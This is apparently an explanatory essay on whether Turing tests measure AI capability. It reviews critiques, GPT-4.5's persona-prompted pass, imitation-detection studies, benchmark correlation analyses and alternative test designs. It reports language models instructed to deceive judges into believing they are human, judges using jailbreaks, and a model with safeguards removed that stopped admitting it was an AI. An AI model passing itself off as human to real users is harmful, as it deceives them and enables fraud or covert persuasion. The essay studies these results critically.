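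The rejoinder was probably right about that program, but French's broader claim now looks doubtful. Today's language models learn from far more text and make much richer use of context, so they can pick up many human associations without a body. The test is still a poor measure of general intelligence, because a model that learned to rate Flugblogs as people do would resemble people more closely without improving at most other things.

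In a five-minute test, a witness asked for 50 to 100 ratings would have only three to six seconds for each. French's judge is also unusually well prepared, having surveyed people beforehand. Ordinary judges conduct no such survey, so they are much less likely to expose an intelligent machine this way. His argument therefore applies most strongly to the expert judges that Dennett's defence calls for. As judges get better at detecting anything that isn't human, they will reject a larger number of intelligent machines.

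### The difficulty of proving that there is no difference

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the test as a goal for research. They pointed out that the experiment succeeds when judges find no difference between the machine and the human. That result could mean that there is no difference, or that the judges asked the wrong questions.

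Part of this problem is statistical. Suppose judges are right in 50 of 100 games. That result is consistent with a machine that nobody can detect, but also with judges who would be right almost 60% of the time in a longer experiment. If they are right in 500 of 1,000 games, the plausible upper limit falls to about 53%. A researcher can therefore decide in advance how large a difference from 50% to ignore, and run enough games to rule out a larger one. But the result covers only those judges and the questions they asked, so running more games with them can't show what a more knowledgeable judge would have noticed.

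Hayes and Ford also complained that the test can't measure partial progress. They estimated that a man who failed to seem feminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose Turing's original game. Suppose a judge catches every slip in a 20-reply conversation, and the slips occur independently. A machine that slips in 30% of its replies passes about once in 1,250 games, and one that slips in 20% passes about once in 87. A researcher running 50 games with each would probably see no passes from either, despite the improvement. Real judges miss some slips, so a win rate can rise gradually, for example from 10% to 30%, and the objection is somewhat overstated. But the rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability, because judges' standards change. Hayes and Ford noted that some early Loebner programs gave themselves away by resembling ELIZA, which had once seemed quite human.

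Hayes and Ford worried most about what the test would encourage people to build. To beat a human opponent, a machine has to hide its superhuman abilities and manage the judge's impression of it, which makes it "an artificial con artist". They compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. The Wright brothers succeeded by separating lift, stability and control and solving each problem in turn, without trying to imitate a bird. Hayes and Ford wanted researchers in artificial intelligence to pursue similar functional goals, including useful abilities that no human has.

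### Thinking and capability

Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, and set aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. General capability is closer to the second sense. Block's machine could hold a good conversation for an hour, whatever it lacked inside, so his argument is mainly about whether a machine thinks. Dennett's defence is also mainly about thinking, since a test that only thinkers can pass need not show which of two thinkers can do more.

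Block's example does show that stored answers are no evidence that a system can handle tasks its makers did not prepare it for. His machine cannot reply once the hour is up, and its earlier replies would not have revealed that it was about to stop. Real systems have a milder version of this problem, called contamination, when their training data contain test questions or answers. Shieber's sampling argument helps here, because answers to unpredictable questions can support conclusions about questions that nobody asked. But a sample of conversations supports conclusions only about conversation, and is much weaker evidence of whether a system can carry out a long project.

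French's argument and Hayes and Ford's apply directly to capability, whether or not machines think. A machine could reason and plan far better than any human and still fail the test because it rated the name "Flugblogs" highly.

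## GPT-4.5 and the three-party Turing test

A language model first passed a carefully controlled three-party Turing test in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiment. The paper was released in March 2025 and published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Judges who compared GPT-4.5 with a real person picked the model as the human in 73% of games. When the model had shorter instructions, judges picked it in only 36% of games.

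### The experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the study with 126 psychology students there. They then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with the human witness and the machine at the same time, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length.

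After at most five minutes, the judge chose one witness as the human and gave a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes. A typical judge therefore sent each witness only about four messages.

The main models tested were GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with two sets of instructions. The short version told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It also supplied the rules, some recent news and a few facts that the human players would know. The longer version added a persona prompt, which told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

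ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, provided a baseline. GPT-4o received only the short instructions.

The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't adjust the pass mark afterwards. A machine would pass unless judges identified the human significantly more often than chance. Inattentive judges would also score near 50%, so the researchers included ELIZA to check that judges could recognise a weak program.

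| Machine witness | Win rate, all games | With student judges | With online judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, short instructions | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Both groups of judges identified the human more often than chance when the machine was ELIZA, but not when it was GPT-4.5 or Llama with a persona. GPT-4.5 did better than it needed to pass, since both groups picked it as the human significantly more than 50% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Llama did this only with the online judges.

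Hayes and Ford had complained that a pass is just a failure to find a difference. That objection doesn't apply to GPT-4.5's 73%, because the judges did find a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. It still applies to some of the other scores. By the same rule, both models also passed with the online judges when the models had only the short instructions. But GPT-4.5's 42% came from just 76 games, too few to show that it was below chance. At the same rate over about 110 games, it would have failed.

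Five minutes isn't long, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games and 205 more online participants. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed, although GPT-5's lead over chance was only marginally significant.

### One model, two scores

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% with no change to the model. That 37-point gain was nearly three times the 13-point gap between GPT-4.5 with short instructions and ELIZA. In a measure of capability, a change of instructions should matter much less than the difference between a leading language model and a script from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 also beat Llama by 17 points when both had a persona, but they were about level without one.

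ELIZA was judged human slightly more often than GPT-4o (23% of the time against 21%), but the gap is too small to show that ELIZA was better at the game. Each played about 130 games, so the result is compatible with a true lead of up to about 12 points for ELIZA or 8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also had no persona prompt. In an earlier two-party test where it did have one, judges took it for a human 77% of the time. The two formats aren't directly comparable, but the persona prompt probably explains much of the difference.

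Still, a useful measure of capability should easily separate GPT-4o from ELIZA, with or without a persona. GPT-4o could write computer programs and translate between languages, while ELIZA mostly rearranged what people typed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which ELIZA did better than all four versions of GPT-3.5 and three of the eight versions of GPT-4.

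Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave like the chatbots they knew. One found it sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." ELIZA had no paranoid character to explain its odd replies, as PARRY did, but people's experience of polite, helpful assistants made it seem more human.

The scores are no better at showing progress from one model to the next. Among online judges, GPT-4.5 scored 76% and the newer GPT-5 scored 59%. If the win rate measured capability, OpenAI's models would have got worse. More likely, the longer games gave judges more chances to notice something odd, or the persona suited GPT-4.5 better. Llama's score with online judges also fell, from 65% to 56%, though that drop could be chance. Because both the model and the length of the games changed, the scores alone can't show why GPT-5 did worse.

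Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a persona undermines the pass. They point out that every AI system needs instructions or programming of some kind, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. A language model with no prompt would fail trivially, because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the character without a prompt. These are good reasons to accept that GPT-4.5 can pass, but the win rate is still a poor measure of general capability, because a developer could raise it a lot without making the model better at other tasks.

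GPT-4.5 was told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but it didn't work out how to do so without the prompt's instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models are better at appearing human than at figuring out what that takes. The people who wrote the prompt therefore deserve some of the credit for the 73%.

### What the judges asked

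Judges could ask about almost anything, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and that figure includes questions about the news. They made small talk in 61%, asking about things like the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or personal experiences in 50%. The percentages overlap because Jones and Bergen, who classified the questions, counted some games under several headings. Judges also had little room for something like a chess problem, with about four messages for each witness.

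The judges' most common reasons for their verdicts concerned a witness's writing style (27%), such as a typing error, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Judges mentioned knowledge and reasoning much less often.

Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge thought a witness was human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing had expected a machine playing the game to get some sums wrong on purpose. Jones and Bergen point out that today's models have to feign ignorance of anything that most people don't know.

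The most successful judges said something strange, for example by hitting keys at random, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that good judges may simply be more likely to try unusual methods. The rules in Boston in 1991 had forbidden gibberish, which now looks like one of the more useful methods. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a huge amount of text about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe them easily.

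The choice of judges mattered too. Llama with a persona scored 45% with the students and 65% with the online judges. The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they were also more accurate than the online judges with every strategy but one. They may have benefited from sharing slang and a campus with the human witnesses. Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably more accurate.

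Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain a pass, because the machine in a three-party game has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. This is true, but it is less reassuring if judges decide largely on style. The human witnesses had no coaching, and a machine with good instructions about what judges expect can beat uncoached people. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

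### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

In earlier three-party tests of language models, by contrast, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues ran one of these tests at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, using OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They excluded computer science and philosophy students because Turing had wanted judges who weren't experts on machines. They set no time limit, and the games lasted about 14 minutes on average. Of the 37 judges, 36 identified the machine.

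The researchers also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges took about 24 minutes on average and correctly identified the man in only 16 games (43%), a result consistent with guessing. On the researchers' reading of Turing, GPT-4-Turbo would pass if judges were about as inaccurate when facing it, but they were far more accurate. GPT-4.5 with a persona would have met this standard, since Jones and Bergen's judges were right in only 27% of its games. Those judges, however, came from a different population.

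Temtsin and colleagues partly attributed earlier passes to five-minute limits, which they think are based on a misreading of Turing's forecast. They also noted that the slangy young character in Jones and Bergen's previous experiment resembled Eugene Goostman. Their criticism of the persona has some merit, given how much the score falls without it.

The time limit is a less convincing explanation. The models still passed in Jones and Bergen's later games, which lasted 15 minutes, about as long as the average game in New Zealand. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between the length of their own games and the judges' accuracy.

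GPT-4-Turbo's prompt also gave it a persona, a Canterbury student who made frequent grammatical errors, but specified formal language, replies of no more than two sentences and few questions in return. A student who writes formally and makes frequent mistakes is probably less convincing than one who uses slang. The two studies also used different models, judges and settings, so comparing them can't show how much the prompts contributed.

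With one mistaken verdict in 37, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of about 3%, lower than ELIZA's in any of Jones and Bergen's studies, even though GPT-4-Turbo was clearly the more capable program. The low score was also a poor guide to later results. Temtsin and colleagues wrote that they did not dare to estimate how long conversational programs would need to have any chance of passing, but Jones and Bergen released their GPT-4.5 results the same year.

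### The case that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in a *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. The pass was one part of their much broader argument. Their co-author Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, is not the Benjamin Bergen who worked on the experiment.

They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They take this to require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. They drop requirements that people don't apply to each other, since an intelligent person can make mistakes, be ignorant of whole subjects and needn't outperform everyone else. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain. They want to judge machines as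 people judge each other, by what they say and do, and to rely on accumulated evidence rather than a single test.

Johnson explains that they sort this evidence into three levels. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that this was more than anyone asks of an individual human.

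Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces several of their answers to objections. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. On models' lack of bodies, they reply that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. They accept that models state falsehoods confidently, but point out that humans with false memories do too. Models may also need far more examples than children do, but they argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn can be as good as one who took a single year.

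This argument for general intelligence depends mainly on expert-level tasks, which have little to do with passing for a person, and very little on the Turing test. If GPT-4.5 had never received a persona prompt and had failed the test, the olympiad results would be the same and the argument would be almost as strong.

### The replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on tests isn't the same as flexible ability in the real world. They cite Goostman as proof that a program can pass a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also argue that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one comparison, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but people tended to withhold judgment when they had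 little evidence, while the models still gave confident answers.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' criticism of the Turing test is well supported, but it doesn't carry over directly to the expert level, because charm may sway a judge in a chat but can't make a wrong answer to an olympiad problem right. A critic of the olympiad results would need to argue, for instance, that the model had seen similar problems in training or that its skill disappears when the task changes slightly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make both arguments about benchmarks in general. Their list of weaknesses in the models of early 2026, including trouble with long chains of reasoning, has dated faster than the rest of their reply.

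In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two similar black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence. Establishing general intelligence would require showing that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does. That standard seems too strict, because any machine that follows the laws of physics would fail it once people understood the machine well enough, and humans would fail it too if we had a complete account of the brain.

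In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revived the lookup table argument that good answers alone don't establish intelligence. He added that a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that many people have spent years making imitation fruit. The comparison fits GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt very well, because the prompt told it to appear human. It is weaker when a model solves a difficult problem, because a correct solution is useful whatever produced it.

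Two other contributors criticised particular steps in the argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then set aside tasks that involve a body. Will Conner thought the comparison with the Oracle was much too quick, because general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when circumstances change. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traced the whole case to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do.

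Many of these disagreements are about what intelligence is, and a better test wouldn't resolve them. *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a more important problem for measurement by describing human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". The answer to the question in the Comment's title may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another. If so, a single verdict hides the differences between systems that matter most for tracking progress.

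### Humanlikeness

Benjamin Bergen draws a narrower conclusion from his own experiment, saying of the Turing test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." He told UC San Diego that machines can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can, so a lack of brainpower no longer gives them away. A machine in 1950 would have failed mainly because it couldn't do what people do, but the models that passed in 2025 succeeded partly by making the kinds of mistakes that people make.

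This reading fits the results much better than the idea that the test measures capability, because it explains why a persona could double GPT-4.5's score and why ignorance was a good sign that a participant was human. On this reading, the test is still useful to anyone worried about fraud or covert persuasion, since it directly measures how easily a model can pass for a person in a short chat.

Even "humanlikeness" may be too generous a term for what the test measures, since GPT-4.5 can't have been more like a human than the humans were. Jones and Bergen suggest that the score reflects how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person and how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Those ideas can change quickly. If people learn to associate chatbots with slang and shyness, the same model with the same prompt will score lower. Judges in 2025 had not learned that association, but a judge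 who always picked the witness that seemed less human would have been right in about 73% of GPT-4.5's games.

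## Imitation compared with accuracy across six tasks

GPT-4.5's results suggest that a Turing test measures how human a machine seems, but the evidence comes from a few models playing one game. A broader check is to give many systems several tasks and see whether the most accurate ones are also the ones people mistake for humans. In their September 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues report doing part of this. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then had 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges label them in 72,191 tests.

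The researchers concluded that skill at imitation was only weakly related to accuracy, although they compared the two directly in only one task. Scores on ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, tend to rise and fall together.

### Six tasks and one measure

Three of the tasks used language: writing a caption for a picture, naming a word that goes with a cue word, and chatting for up to 24 messages. In two of the three vision tasks, people and machines named the main colour in a picture or listed three objects in it. In the third, machines predicted where a person's eyes would move. Judges saw one answer at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. For the chats, they read a finished conversation and labelled both speakers, so they couldn't ask questions.

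The study's main measure, imitation detectability, is the average of how often judges label human answers as human and how often they label machine answers as machine. For captions these rates were 67% and 46%, so the detectability was (0.67 + 0.46) / 2, or about 0.57. The score is 1 when judges always tell the machine from people and 0.5 when they can't, so a lower score means a better imitator.

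| Task | Human answers labelled human | Machine answers labelled machine | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | Below 0.58 |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

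A bad judge can also produce an average score of 0.5. Someone who tosses a coin gets half of the humans and half of the machines right, and someone who calls everything human gets all the humans right and all the machines wrong.

In Zhang and colleagues' checks, the judges' answers were split fairly evenly between "human" and "machine", and they were right more than 75% of the time on trap questions, such as a caption that just repeated one word. These checks show that the judges were paying attention, but not that they could pick up subtle differences. In the eye-movement task, they noticed 82% of the time when a gaze never left one random point. But when the researchers laid a real person's eye movements over the wrong picture, the judges were right only 50% of the time. The 0.57 for that task probably reflects how badly people read eye movements at least as much as how well machines imitate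 them.

The measure also leaves little room to tell good imitators apart. GPT-4o, the only model the researchers tested on all six tasks, scored between 0.44 and 0.56. Its 0.44 for listing objects means judges were wrong more often than right, as they were when GPT-4.5 used its persona.

Judges did much better when they could ask questions. In ten short three-party games with GPT-3.5-Turbo, they were right every time, though with so few games their true accuracy could have been about 70%. The model sometimes identified itself as an AI when a judge asked about something personal or unsafe. The researchers then ran 188 more trials using a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled, and judges began to make mistakes. The change of model may explain some of this, but removing a safeguard can make a machine harder to detect without making it more capable.

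### Accurate captions and human ones

The direct comparison with accuracy covers nine captioning systems. The researchers scored the systems' captions with BLEU and CIDEr, two standard metrics based on how many words and phrases a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr gives extra weight to phrases that are distinctive of that picture.

On these metrics, a model called GIT wrote better captions than one called BLIP, but BLIP imitated people better. Judges recognised BLIP's captions as machine-made only 37% of the time, compared with 60% for ClipCap, the easiest to spot of the five systems in the main experiment. Averaging each figure with the 67% for human captions gives a detectability of 0.52 for BLIP and about 0.64 for ClipCap. BLIP and a fourth model, OFA, were about equally hard to detect even though their caption scores differed.

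A machine's accuracy can differ from how well it imitates people, because people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog so well hidden in a picture that most people take it for a wolf. A machine that answers "wolf" is wrong but responds as most people would, so correctly answering "dog" would make it stand out.

But some of their results suggest that better systems may be better imitators over a wide enough range of ability. Three large general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, imitated people at least as well as the specialised captioning systems did, and an older system called SCST was easier to detect. In the object task, Detectron was the best imitator, fooling judges 49% of the time against 35% for the runner-up, and it also did very well on standard accuracy metrics.

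The comparison covers nine systems, which is too few to show that imitation and accuracy are unrelated, and most of those systems were old by 2026. The preprint calls the correlation "minimal", but its main text gives no coefficient. Even a measured correlation of zero in a sample this small would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.66. The comparison does show that a more accurate system can be a worse imitator, which is enough to make imitation unreliable for ranking two similar systems.

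Another problem is that BLEU and CIDEr score captions by their similarity to human ones, so a correct caption in unusual words scores badly. These metrics therefore partly measure humanlikeness. This makes the disagreement over GIT and BLIP more surprising, since we would expect two measures of closeness to people to agree. It also makes the disagreement less informative about capability, because neither measure isolates whether a caption is true.

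### BlenderBot and the choice of judge

In the conversation task, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, imitated people slightly better than the newer ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-3.5 could do much more, but Meta had built BlenderBot for casual chat.

BlenderBot's score also depended on its partner. Judges labelled it human 67% of the time when it talked to another copy of itself, slightly above the 64% for people talking to each other. When it talked to a person, the figure fell to 49%. This 18-point difference makes the score a poor measure of BlenderBot's abilities, which were the same in both cases.

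The ranking changed again when the judge was a program. The researchers trained a simple classifier, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers and learns a boundary between human and machine examples. The classifier detected BlenderBot most easily, although people had found it the hardest chatbot to detect, and had the most trouble with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. People read whole conversations while the classifier processed single sentences, so BlenderBot may have chatted believably in wording that a program could easily recognise. Neither ranking matches what the chatbots could do, since Curie was weaker than the larger GPT-3 model in the same test.

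The classifiers' high scores call for some caution, partly because the classifiers had far more labelled examples than the human judges. With only 40 examples, the caption classifier did worse than people. The 0.94 for word associations is also inflated, because some of the classifiers relied on the same word data as the systems they were judging. The classifiers had also partly learned patterns specific to particular systems, so they were less accurate on systems missing from their training examples. On conversations from such systems, they did slightly worse than people.

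The researchers also replaced GPT-3 chats that got stuck repeating a sentence, and left out an older chatbot, DialoGPT, because it talked so badly. A chatbot that repeats itself is both weak and easy to detect, so leaving out such cases makes imitation look less connected to ability than it is. The exclusions are still reasonable in a study of how well machines can imitate people, and Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure intelligence.

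### The factor that ordinary benchmarks share

The research group Epoch AI compared how the same models rank on different benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on two benchmarks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

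Psychologists found a similar pattern in people over a century ago. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman explained this with a shared factor he called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive. Krakauer also points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has.

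Principal component analysis can estimate the factor by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, at 0.19 to 0.30, so a model scores highly on it by doing well on nearly every benchmark.

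Another method works even when models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. They predict a model's score as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

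Their estimates of *C* include 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. On an imaginary benchmark with *D* = 2.09 and α = 3, these models would score about 28%, 50% and 84%. On one with *D* = 0 and the same slope, all three would score above 99%, so the benchmark would be saturated.

A computer finds the values by starting every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusting them and the slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that were tested on several benchmarks make the rest comparable. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their scores on B help place A and C on the same scale.

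The method works fairly well, although it assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is not strictly true. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The capability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in a different kind of measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete (on a logarithmic scale), while a typical single benchmark explained 62%. The clearest exceptions were Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

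Epoch AI now uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

These correlations come partly from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, and Epoch AI notes that this raises the correlations. The component analysis also filled in missing scores using similar models, which probably made the benchmarks look more alike. The contrast with the nine captioning systems is therefore less sharp than it appears.

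It is also unclear why the factor exists. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The analysis also found a weak second component, associated with doing well at computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, on which Claude models scored highest. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, where a single number would stop working as a proxy if developers began to concentrate on different abilities.

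### Turing test scores on the same scale

Epoch AI lists no conversation test among the benchmarks in its component analysis, so that analysis can't show whether win rates follow the common factor. The capability estimates allow only a rough comparison. They rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o but below GPT-5. Jones and Bergen measured a higher win rate for GPT-4.5 than for either of the other two models, although GPT-5's games were longer.

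A proper test would give at least twenty models the same instructions, judges and time limit, then compare their win rates with their estimated capabilities. With twenty models, two unrelated measures would rarely show a correlation above 0.44, well below the 0.73 that is typical of benchmarks. The models would need to be of similar age, because a program like ELIZA and a current model could otherwise produce a high correlation almost by themselves. Running the test with and without a persona prompt would also show how much the prompt changes the ranking.

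## Changing the judge to experts, machines or voters

Most judges in a short chat make small talk and decide based on style, which rewards a machine for seeming human. Several researchers have tried to improve the conversation test by changing the judge or the question. Specialists could spot convincing but unfounded answers about their own subject, and other machines could generate harder questions than most people ask. Ordinary people could also remain the judges but pick the better answer instead of the more human one.

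### Experts questioning experts

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, spent decades building expert systems, programs that rival specialists in one narrow field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) objected that the judge in a Turing test has to assess many different abilities with a single verdict on whether the machine seems human. A machine as good as Einstein at inventing physical theories would fail if it handled everyday language badly. He therefore proposed a separate test of the quality of a machine's reasoning.

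The organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies questions two hidden witnesses, a fellow member and the computer. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of members and limit everyone to the field's jargon so that ordinary language doesn't decide the result. The computer succeeds if, in at least one of the three fields, the judges can't reliably pick out their colleague.

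This removes the shortcut that helped Eugene Goostman, because a program posing as an eminent astrophysicist can't plausibly keep dodging questions about stars the way one posing as a schoolboy can. Expert judges should also be less likely to repeat the mistake over Cynthia Clay in Boston, because they know how much a real specialist knows.

The pass mark is open to Hayes and Ford's objection, because a short test can miss a real difference. Suppose the judges are right in 70% of rounds and play ten rounds in each field. To do significantly better than chance in a field, they need at least nine correct answers, and they will get that many only about 15% of the time. The computer would then win at least one field in more than 99% of tests, even though the judges identify it in most rounds. A hundred rounds per field would solve this, but would require a lot of time from eminent people.

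Feigenbaum also noticed that a computer far beyond human ability would be easy to identify, because it would offer theories that no human had reached. His test compares the machine with a leading specialist instead of a typical adult, which leaves much more room to measure progress, but a machine that surpassed the specialist would still lose. A companion challenge in the same paper looks more useful as a measure. A program has to learn a field by reading textbooks, with people supplying at most a tenth of the new material, and is tested to see whether it has reached the level of a college major, a master's degree or a PhD.

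### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules.

Each man, or his stand-in, sits on a three-person committee, and the two choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Every judge interviews each human and the computer for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The witnesses may invent their life histories. Afterwards, each judge labels all four as human or machine and ranks them from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges, and its median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three humans.

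Two hours give a judge time to follow up on evasions. A typical judge in Jones and Bergen's experiment had about four messages for each witness and could hardly do so. But with a panel of only three, the result depends heavily on chance. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of being fooled, the computer would fool two or more of them in 22% of trials. A full session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Over three trials, its chance of success would be about 52% if it had to pass only one and 1% if it had to pass all three.

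The two men disagreed about how much a good judge could expose. Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks simpler than human-level intelligence could pass a properly designed test. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from having bodies, senses and feelings, and that much of this knowledge is never written down. A machine that learned by reading would lack it, and a smart judge could ask about it. Kapor's argument now looks weak, since questions about human experience were among the least useful in Jones and Bergen's games. But their judges had only a few minutes, and a made-up life may be harder to sustain for two hours.

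GPT-4.5's pass didn't settle the bet because the committee's rules require much longer interviews. Kurzweil can win early if a computer passes before the deadline. Otherwise, according to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), the foundation, which runs the wager, will decide it when the end date passes. The bet was still open in October 2025, when the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Barnett (2020) had posed the question there in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

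Kurzweil expected a machine that reached human intelligence to "soar past it", but the rules of the bet give no credit for that.

### Machines as judges

Walsh (2017) proposed in *The Meta-Turing Test* that all the humans and machines in a test should judge one another. To pass, a machine must regularly convince the humans that it is human and identify the machines that the humans identify. A program that only dodges questions would fail as a judge. A program that only administers a standard quiz might judge well, but people would notice the quiz. Walsh also suggested 30-minute conversations and a rule that every participant must be, or imitate, a college-educated adult. That rule would have excluded Goostman's schoolboy persona.

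In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in group chats with 17 people and 19 language models. Four participants at a time talked for three minutes, and then each said which of the others were human. People still sometimes took models for humans. In both designs the machine still has to pass as human, so it gains nothing by being more capable than a person.

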